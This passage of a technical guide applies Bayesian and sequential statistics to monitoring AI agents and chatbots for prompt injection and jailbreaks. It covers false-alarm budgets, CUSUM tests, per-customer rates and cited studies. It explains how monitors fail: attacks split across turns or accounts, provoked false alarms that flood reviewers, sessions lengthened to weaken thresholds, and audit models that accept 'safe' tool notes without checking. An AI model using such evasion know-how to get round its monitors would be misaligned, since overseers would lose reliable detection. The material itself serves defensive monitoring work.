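| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 91.9% | 80.3% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ProtectAI v1 and too high for the other five. Part of the gap comes from using an average n, which overstates the result when tasks vary in length. The rest probably comes from false alarms that cluster within tasks.

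Clustering can greatly affect how many longer sessions have a false alarm. Suppose each session has 200 documents, and all of a detector's false alarms come from one kind of page, such as a security newsletter. These pages appear in 2% of sessions, with 10 in each of those sessions, and the detector flags every one. The false-alarm rate per document is 0.1%, but only 2% of sessions have a false alarm, compared with 18% if false alarms were independent.

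### Setting the threshold from a session budget

An operator who accepts a false alarm in a share B of harmless sessions can solve the formula for the rate per check:

FPR per check = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) ≈ B / n.

For a 1% budget and 200 documents, each check may have a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. Using B / n keeps the overall rate within budget however the checks are correlated, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But if false alarms cluster, the threshold is stricter than necessary, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught within the budget. Under the two-bell-curve model, a detector that catches 70% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 15% at 0.005%.

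The operator can avoid guessing the correlation by calibrating on the highest score from each harmless session. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents, sets the threshold among those maxima with the same binomial calculation as the umbrella rule. Limiting false alarms to 1% of sessions takes at least 299 harmless sessions. At 200 documents each, that is about 60,000 documents, roughly the number needed to establish a rate of 0.005% per document, but the session method does not assume that documents within a session are independent.

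The session threshold also depends on session length. If agents start reading 400 documents instead of 200, the false-alarm rate per session may nearly double. The operator could raise the threshold for longer sessions, but an attacker could then weaken the detector by lengthening a session, for example by planting many harmless pages.

The operator can also divide the budget unevenly between checks. If half of a 1% budget is split equally over 200 document checks, each can have a false-alarm rate of 0.0025%, which leaves 0.5% for a single check before the agent sends a payment. The payment check can then have a much lower threshold than the document checks, and false alarms still can't affect more than 1% of sessions.

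## Updating the belief that an attack is under way

An operator who receives an alert needs to know the probability that an attack is under way, given that alert and all the detector's earlier results. This probability changes with every check and is easiest to update as odds.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of an attack are its probability divided by the probability that there is none. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

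new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of an alert is TPR / FPR, and that of a check that raises no alert is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one session in 10,000 is an attack. An alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 80, and no alert multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.20. The table shows the result of several alerts in a row if the checks are independent.

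| Alerts | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 80 to 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6,400 to 9,999 | 39% |
| 3 | 512,000 to 9,999 | 98% |

A check that raises no alert also lowers the odds of an attack. One alert followed by three silent checks multiplies the odds by 80 × 0.202³, or about 0.66, which leaves the belief below where it started.

The table assumes that an attack, if there is one, affects every check, as when a user tries one jailbreak after another. The arithmetic is different for an agent that reads 200 documents, at most one of which contains an injection. Alerts on different documents then point to different culprits, and the likelihood ratio for the whole session is the average of the documents' ratios instead of their product. With k alerts it is

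(k × 80 + (200 − k) × 0.20) / 200.

One alert gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6 for an attack, and three alerts give 1.4. A harmless session of this length produces two false alarms on average, so a single alert slightly lowers the probability that the session contains an attack, although it still raises the probability that the flagged document is malicious.

### Three alerts with one cause

Suppose the agent opens the same article about prompt injection three times, and the detector gives it the same score each time. After the first alert, the other two are certain whether or not there is an attack, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 0.8%. Software that multiplies the odds by 80 for each alert would output 98%.

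Alerts in one session are more often related than identical. The operator can model this by adding a third hypothesis, that the session contains a benign trigger. Each hypothesis has a probability proportional to its share of sessions times the chance of seeing the observed alerts if it is true. In the next table, the two harmless hypotheses together still give a false-alarm rate of 1% per check.

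| Hypothesis | Share of sessions | Chance of an alert at each check | After one alert | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.01% | 80% | 0.79% | 0.78% | 0.70% |
| Benign trigger | 1% | 90% | 89.4% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Neither | 98.99% | 0.1% | 9.8% | 0.01% | almost 0% |

Repeated alerts rule out stray false alarms but can't distinguish an attack from a benign trigger, since both set off the detector at most checks. Benign triggers are 100 times as common as attacks, so repeated alerts can't raise the belief in an attack above about 1%. Raising it further takes another kind of evidence. If a second, differently built detector fires on 70% of attacks and 5% of benign triggers, its alert multiplies the odds of an attack versus a benign trigger by 14 and raises the belief in an attack from 0.7% to about 9%. A reviewer can settle whether it is an attack by opening the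 article.

A simpler model needs no list of triggers. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) study physical machines whose sensors an attacker may falsify, and they let the chance of a false alarm depend on whether the previous check raised one. Suppose a harmless item has a 50% chance of raising an alert right after a false alarm. The first alert in a session still multiplies the odds of an attack by 80, but each consecutive alert after it multiplies them by only 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6. Three alerts in a row then give a belief of 2%. Operators can estimate that 50% chance from harmless traffic alone, by counting how often one false alarm follows another.

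The same error can occur when several detectors read one text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a common way of combining detectors, which takes the highest score and adds a bonus for agreement, and notes that this method counts correlated signals twice.

### When a fifth of all sessions raise alerts

Suppose one customer has 1,000 sessions in a week, each checked once, and 200 of them raise alerts. If nearly all are harmless, the false-alarm rate for this customer is about 20%, whatever it is for others. The likelihood ratio of an alert then falls from 80 to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and one alert raises the belief that its session is an attack only from 0.01% to 0.04%.

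The same 200 alerts could come from a campaign. If the false-alarm rate is still 1%, the flag-rate identity gives a base rate of 24%, so about 240 of the sessions would be attacks and 96% of the alerts would be real. Any mixture of the two explanations fits the count equally well. Past experience favours the harmless one, because a campaign would require attacks to be 2,400 times as common as usual. But an operator who always reasons this way will also dismiss the alerts when somebody really has taken over a customer's account.

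Reading a random sample of the alerts quickly distinguishes the two explanations. If 96% of the alerts were real attacks, ten harmless ones in a row would be practically impossible. When every reviewed alert is harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on precision is about 26% after 10 alerts, 9.5% after 30 and 0.6% after 500.

The last figure limits the size of the campaign. Real alerts make up at most 0.6% of the 20% of sessions flagged, or 0.12% of all sessions. At a detection rate of 80%, attacks then make up at most about 0.15% of sessions, so almost all flags are false alarms. The review can't rule out attacks at the usual base rate, because only one alert in 2,500 would then be real, and a sample of 500 would contain no real alerts 82% of the time. To show that precision is below one in 2,500, reviewers would have to check about 7,500 alerts and find them all harmless.

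The limit also assumes that reviewers can recognise an attack and that the alerts are not copies of each other. If 480 of the 500 alerts come from one template in the customer's software, the review gives strong evidence about that template but covers only 20 other alerts, for which it shows only that precision is below 14%. An operator should therefore group alerts by cause before reviewing them and spread the reviews over the groups.

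### Learning the rate from reviewed alerts

A Beta distribution conveniently stores what the operator has learned from reviews about a customer's false-alarm rate. Its two parameters, a and b, behave like counts of false alarms and of harmless sessions that raised no alarm, and its mean is a / (a + b). After each batch of reviews, the operator adds the new counts to a and b.

Suppose the operator starts with Beta(1, 99) for a customer's false-alarm rate, which has a mean of 1% and counts as much as 100 observed sessions. Of the customer's next 2,500 sessions, 500 trigger alerts that reviewers find harmless, and 2,000 trigger none. The distribution becomes Beta(501, 2,099), with a mean of 19.3% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The next alert from this customer multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4.

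The starting weight matters most for new customers, and it should reflect how much customers differ. Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both have a mean of 1%, but the first counts as 100 sessions of evidence and the second as only ten. If five of a new customer's first ten sessions raise confirmed false alarms, the mean of Beta(0.1, 9.9) rises to 25.5%, and the next alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 3. The mean of Beta(1, 99) rises to only 5.5%, and the next alert multiplies the odds by about 15. The operator can fit the starting values to the false-alarm rates of existing customers. If most have very few false alarms and a handful have many, Beta(0.1, 9.9) fits better.

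Old counts become misleading when the customer changes its software. The operator can shrink both parameters by a fixed percentage every month to give recent sessions more weight, or reset them after a known change.

An alert should count as a false alarm only after a reviewer has found it harmless. If the system counts unreviewed alerts as harmless, then during a long campaign it will come to treat the attacker's alerts as normal for that account. When reviewers can read only some of the alerts, they can review a random sample, and the operator can estimate the number of false alarms by multiplying the total number of alerts by the share of the sample that proved harmless.

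### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to treat each new alert as strong evidence of an attack. Suppose each of this customer's sessions has two independent checks with a local false-alarm rate of 20%. Then 4% of its harmless sessions raise two alerts, and a program that still uses the likelihood ratio of 80 for each alert gives those sessions a 39% chance of being an attack, when the correct figure is 0.16%. If the program automatically cut off sessions at that probability, it would cut off about 40 of every 1,000 harmless sessions.

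The opposite mistake is to ignore the customer's alerts altogether. They are still evidence of an attack, because 80% of attacks fall in the 20% of sessions that raise alerts, which gives a ratio of 4. A reviewer with time for 50 sessions will find, on average, four times as many attacks among flagged sessions as in a random sample. A weak alert also adds to other evidence. If an independent signal, such as a login from a new country, has a ratio of 80, it raises the belief to 0.8%, and the alert then raises it to 3.1%. Muting the customer's alerts removes that evidence and lowers the detection rate on its traffic to zero.

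Between these two extremes, the likelihood ratio determines how much weight the operator should give the alert. Whether a 3% belief that an attack is under way justifies any action depends on the consequences of each response.

### Scores and counts

An alert discards most of the information in the score. A score just above the threshold and one far above it produce the same alert, although they may differ greatly in how often harmless text reaches them. To keep the difference, the operator can divide the scores into bands and measure how often attacks and harmless items fall into each. The detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% might look like this:

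| Score | Attacks | Harmless items | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.995 | 60% | 0.2% | 300 | 2.9% |
| 0.97 to 0.995 (alert) | 20% | 0.8% | 25 | 0.25% |
| 0.5 to 0.97 | 12% | 4% | 3 | 0.03% |
| Below 0.5 | 8% | 95% | 0.08 | 0.0008% |

An alert in the top band is twelve times as strong evidence of an attack as an alert in the next band, and some checks that raise no alert still increase the belief that an attack is under way. Each band needs enough labelled items to measure how often attacks and harmless items fall in it. Among 1,000 harmless items, only about two would fall in the top band, so its likelihood ratio of 300 would be very uncertain.

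The Neyman–Pearson lemma is the basis of the best rule for combining detectors' verdicts, and it also gives a reason to rank items by the likelihood ratio of their scores. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses the lemma to justify two jailbreak detectors whose scores approximate the logarithm of this ratio. The approximation can be only as good as the attacks and harmless prompts used to train the detectors.

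Counts carry information too, but only in comparison with what is normal for that user or source. If alerts arrive at random at a rate of λ₀ per day in normal times and λ₁ during a campaign, the likelihood ratio of k alerts in t days is

(λ₁ / λ₀)ᵏ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀) t).

Suppose a campaign would add six alerts a day. For a customer who normally has two alerts a day, seven alerts today give a likelihood ratio of 41. For a customer who normally has 20, 25 alerts give a ratio of 1.7. Both customers had five more alerts than usual, but five extra are common when the normal count is 20. If alerts arrive in bursts, both ratios are too extreme.

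Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, apply this formula to company security logs. They simulated 50 events a second normally and 80 during an attack that began after 35 seconds. The belief passed their threshold for isolating the network, 21.9%, at 58 seconds. By the formula, one typical second of attack multiplies the odds by about 2,000, so the 23-second delay looks long. The likely cause is the time before the attack, when each typical second divides the odds by about 670 and leaves the belief far below any sensible value. Their algorithm includes a lower limit on the belief, and a limit of one in a million would cut the delay to about two seconds. They acknowledge that the model assumes independent alerts and constant error rates.

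A detector can also count scores just below the threshold. The system in *Beyond Pattern Matching* keeps a moving average, for each source, of how often its texts narrowly miss the threshold, and lowers the threshold for that source when the average gets too high. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, after ten texts from one source scored 0.65, the system blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63 but passed a text with the same score from another source. The test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would wrongly block texts from a harmless source whose ordinary documents always score 0.65. Comparing each source with its own reviewed history would reduce that risk.

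### Tests that run check by check

Multiplying likelihood ratios as checks arrive also tells the operator when to stop. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald devised a sequential test that raises an alarm when the product reaches an upper limit and clears the session when it falls to a lower one. For a false-alarm probability α and a miss probability β, the limits are approximately

upper = (1 − β) / α and lower = β / (1 − α).

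With α = 0.1% and β = 10%, the thresholds for raising the alarm and clearing the session are 900 and 0.1. If the likelihood ratio is 80 for an alert and 0.20 for a silent check, two alerts in a row trigger the alarm and two silent checks clear the session. For the customer with a local false-alarm rate of 20%, the ratios are 4 and 0.25, and the alarm requires five more alerts than silent checks, so the test still covers this customer but takes longer to raise an alarm.

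*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that if a related alarm has a limit of 1/α, the chance that a harmless stream ever reaches it is at most α, even if the checks are not independent. The proof requires that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of an event at the next step never exceeds the assumed rate. Benign triggers violate this condition, because once one is in the session, the chance of another alert is far above 1%. So the proof covers some kinds of dependence but not the kind that matters most here. The method also averages over many possible event rates under attack, so the operator need not know the detection rate in advance.

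Wald's test treats a session as under attack from the start or not at all. A session that it has cleared could still turn hostile an hour later. E. S. Page's cumulative sum, the CUSUM introduced earlier for daily counts, addresses this by never letting good behaviour build up credit:

G = max(0, previous G + ln(likelihood ratio)).

Each alert adds 4.4 to the sum, and each check without an alert subtracts 1.6. The threshold here is 8. The last time the sum was zero is a standard estimate of when the attack began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule within single prompts to locate where an optimised string of characters starts.

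A cumulative sum is not a probability. A hidden-state filter gives one by assuming that the session switches between a harmless state and an attack state that the operator can't see. With a for the chance that an attack begins between two checks and e for the chance that one ends, each update has two steps:

1. predicted belief = belief × (1 − e) + (1 − belief) × a
2. new odds = predicted belief / (1 − predicted belief) × likelihood ratio

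Suppose a is 1 in 100,000 and e is 10%, so that without any evidence the belief settles at 1 in 10,000. The next table shows how the belief changes over a session with 20 silent checks, then three alerts, then four more silent checks.

| Check | Cumulative sum | Filter's belief |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 silent checks | 0 | 0.0002% |
| First alert | 4.4 | 0.10% |
| Second alert | 8.8 | 6.6% |
| Third alert | 13.1 | 84% |
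| Silent | 11.5 | 38% |
| Silent | 9.9 | 9.5% |
| Silent | 8.3 | 1.9% |
| Silent | 6.7 | 0.3% |

The cumulative sum passes 8 at the second alert. The filter's belief rises almost as quickly and decays once the alerts stop. Multiplying all the ratios since the start of the session would leave the belief below one in a trillion even after the three alerts, because the 20 silent checks would count as evidence against an attack that had not yet begun.

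Both methods still depend on the ratios being accurate. With the threshold at 8, two false alarms in a row trigger an alarm. Independent false alarms at a rate of 1% do this about once in 10,000 checks, but if half of all false alarms are directly followed by another, it happens about once in 400. Using the smaller ratio of 1.6 for an alert that directly follows another corrects most of this. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that monitors of language model interactions should look for a change in how each observation depends on the past, since the observations are not independent.

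### What the methods assume in use

Network security researchers use filters with more than two states. *ADAPTD* (Kim, Zhu and Dán, 2026) follows an intruder through the parts of a company network, with states for first access, reconnaissance and movement to the next part. It assumes that alerts are independent once the state is known and that false alerts are equally frequent in every state. Its results come from simulations, which can be built to satisfy these assumptions. The model also includes a state in which the intruder has moved on but left an inactive foothold behind, so a quiet area need not count as clean. Such a state would be useful for AI systems too, because a filter without it would treat an attacker who pauses for a few checks as gone.

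A belief can also guide the search for more evidence. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) adds small random variations to a machine tool's commands to reveal an attacker who replays old sensor readings, and makes the variations larger when the belief in an attack rises. It assumes that measurement errors are independent when there is no attack. Andersson and Dán probe a sensor only when the belief lies between two limits, where a new observation is most likely to change the decision. An AI provider could similarly send a session to a slower detector only when the belief is in the middle range.

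Results for cumulative sums are mixed on chatbot conversations. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds up the risk scores of successive turns to detect jailbreaks spread over several messages. It caught 88.7% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.9%, compared with 93.8% and 13.8% without the cumulative sum. The sum therefore raised the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 6.8 to 11.2, but the system caught fewer attacks. A stricter threshold alone might have achieved part of that increase.

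The formula also has a weakness in long sessions. It subtracts the average score for harmless conversations from each turn's score, so harmless turns add zero on average. Because the sum can't fall below zero, random variation slowly pushes it upward. If the variation is independent from turn to turn, the sum will typically be four to five times as high after 100 harmless turns as after five. Subtracting a little more than the average would prevent this, because harmless turns would then lower the sum on average. The effect was probably small in the main test, where conversations had about five turns.

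Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, applied a cumulative sum to 6,000 four-turn conversations in which a harmful request was split into harmless-looking parts. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and in 15.1% of the others. An alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and slightly lowered the probability of a jailbreak. The turns scored no higher than harmless ones, so the sum had no signal to accumulate. Some of the false alarms may have been responses to attempts that the model resisted, because the researchers counted every conversation without a successful jailbreak as clean. Even so, the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

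Attackers can also split a task over many accounts so that no single session looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. When the sum passes a threshold set on held-out data, a language model reads the related sessions together. The monitor removes exact duplicates before adding, so one text sent many times counts once. This partly solves the problem of repeated alerts, though the scores of near-copies of a harmless template would still add up. In simulated traffic, the method caught split attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each session alone, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the tests had at most 100 harmless conversations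 for each harmful one.

### Attacks with an unknown detection rate

Every ratio above assumes a detection rate of 80%, but an operator can know the detection rate only for attacks already collected. For a new kind of attack, it might be anywhere between 0 and 100%. To account for this uncertainty, Andersson and Dán describe the miss rate with a Beta distribution. They treat the false-alarm rate as known because harmless data is plentiful.

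This uncertainty matters much more for silence than for alerts. Suppose the operator considers every detection rate equally likely, and the rate stays the same throughout the session. The average probability of three independent alerts during an attack is then 0.25, compared with 0.8³, or 0.51, for a known rate of 80%, and the belief that an attack is under way reaches 96% instead of 98%. Ten silent checks divide the odds of an attack by about nine million if the rate is known to be 80%, but by only about ten if it is unknown, because the detector may be unable to detect this attack. A long record without alerts is therefore weak evidence against a new kind of attack.

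### False alarms on purpose

Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that they can make a model's safeguards reject legitimate users' requests. If an operator treats each alert as strong proof of an attack, a few provoked alerts could get an innocent user's account suspended. An alert on a web page or email is evidence about whoever wrote the text, so the operator should not count it as evidence against the user who opened it.

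An opponent might flood the reviewers with harmless alerts so that the reviewers or the software learn to discount alerts. If the operator keeps one false-alarm rate for all traffic and the flood raises it from 1% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of every alert falls from 80 to 4, including the alert for the real attack that follows. Keeping a separate rate for each source limits the damage to the sources the opponent controls. A sudden rise in harmless alerts can itself be a sign of manipulation, so the operator can add "somebody is provoking alerts" as a fourth hypothesis, alongside attack, benign trigger and neither. Random reviews also help, because the opponent can't choose which alerts people read.

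### A model that must weigh the warning

Some systems pass the alert to the model that will read the suspicious text and leave the judgement to it. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) put a risk label and a short explanation before the user's query instead of blocking it. They report that this advice improves responses, but describe the benefits mainly for noisy input and questions that test a model's honesty about its limits. Handling these is different from weighing the risk of an attack.

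Their guard model gave a correct label and a consistent explanation for 86% of harmful test queries and 95% of harmless ones. If every error on a harmless query were a false warning, a warning would multiply the odds that a query is harmful by about 17. If one query in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of warnings would be correct. The label is only "harmful" or "harmless", with no probability, so a model that receives a warning and takes it literally will give it too much weight. An operator could state the measured precision in the warning, but would have to test whether the model uses the number.

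Models may also put too much trust in signs that nothing is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested language models that audit program code with the help of notes from an analysis tool. When a note warned that an operation lacked a safeguard, the models checked the code and usually found the safeguard. When a note described the operation as safe, they tended to accept this without checking, although they read the relevant lines correctly when they did look. The pattern appeared in models from more than one vendor. The results don't show whether the models habitually agree with statements that shorten the task or whether the security wording of the prompts made alarms stand out.

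If agents treat scanned documents in the same way, telling them that a detector found no injection could do more harm than a false warning, because a pass from some detectors has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An operator might therefore tell the agent only about alerts. However, the experiment concerned code audits, and agents that read email or web pages may behave differently.
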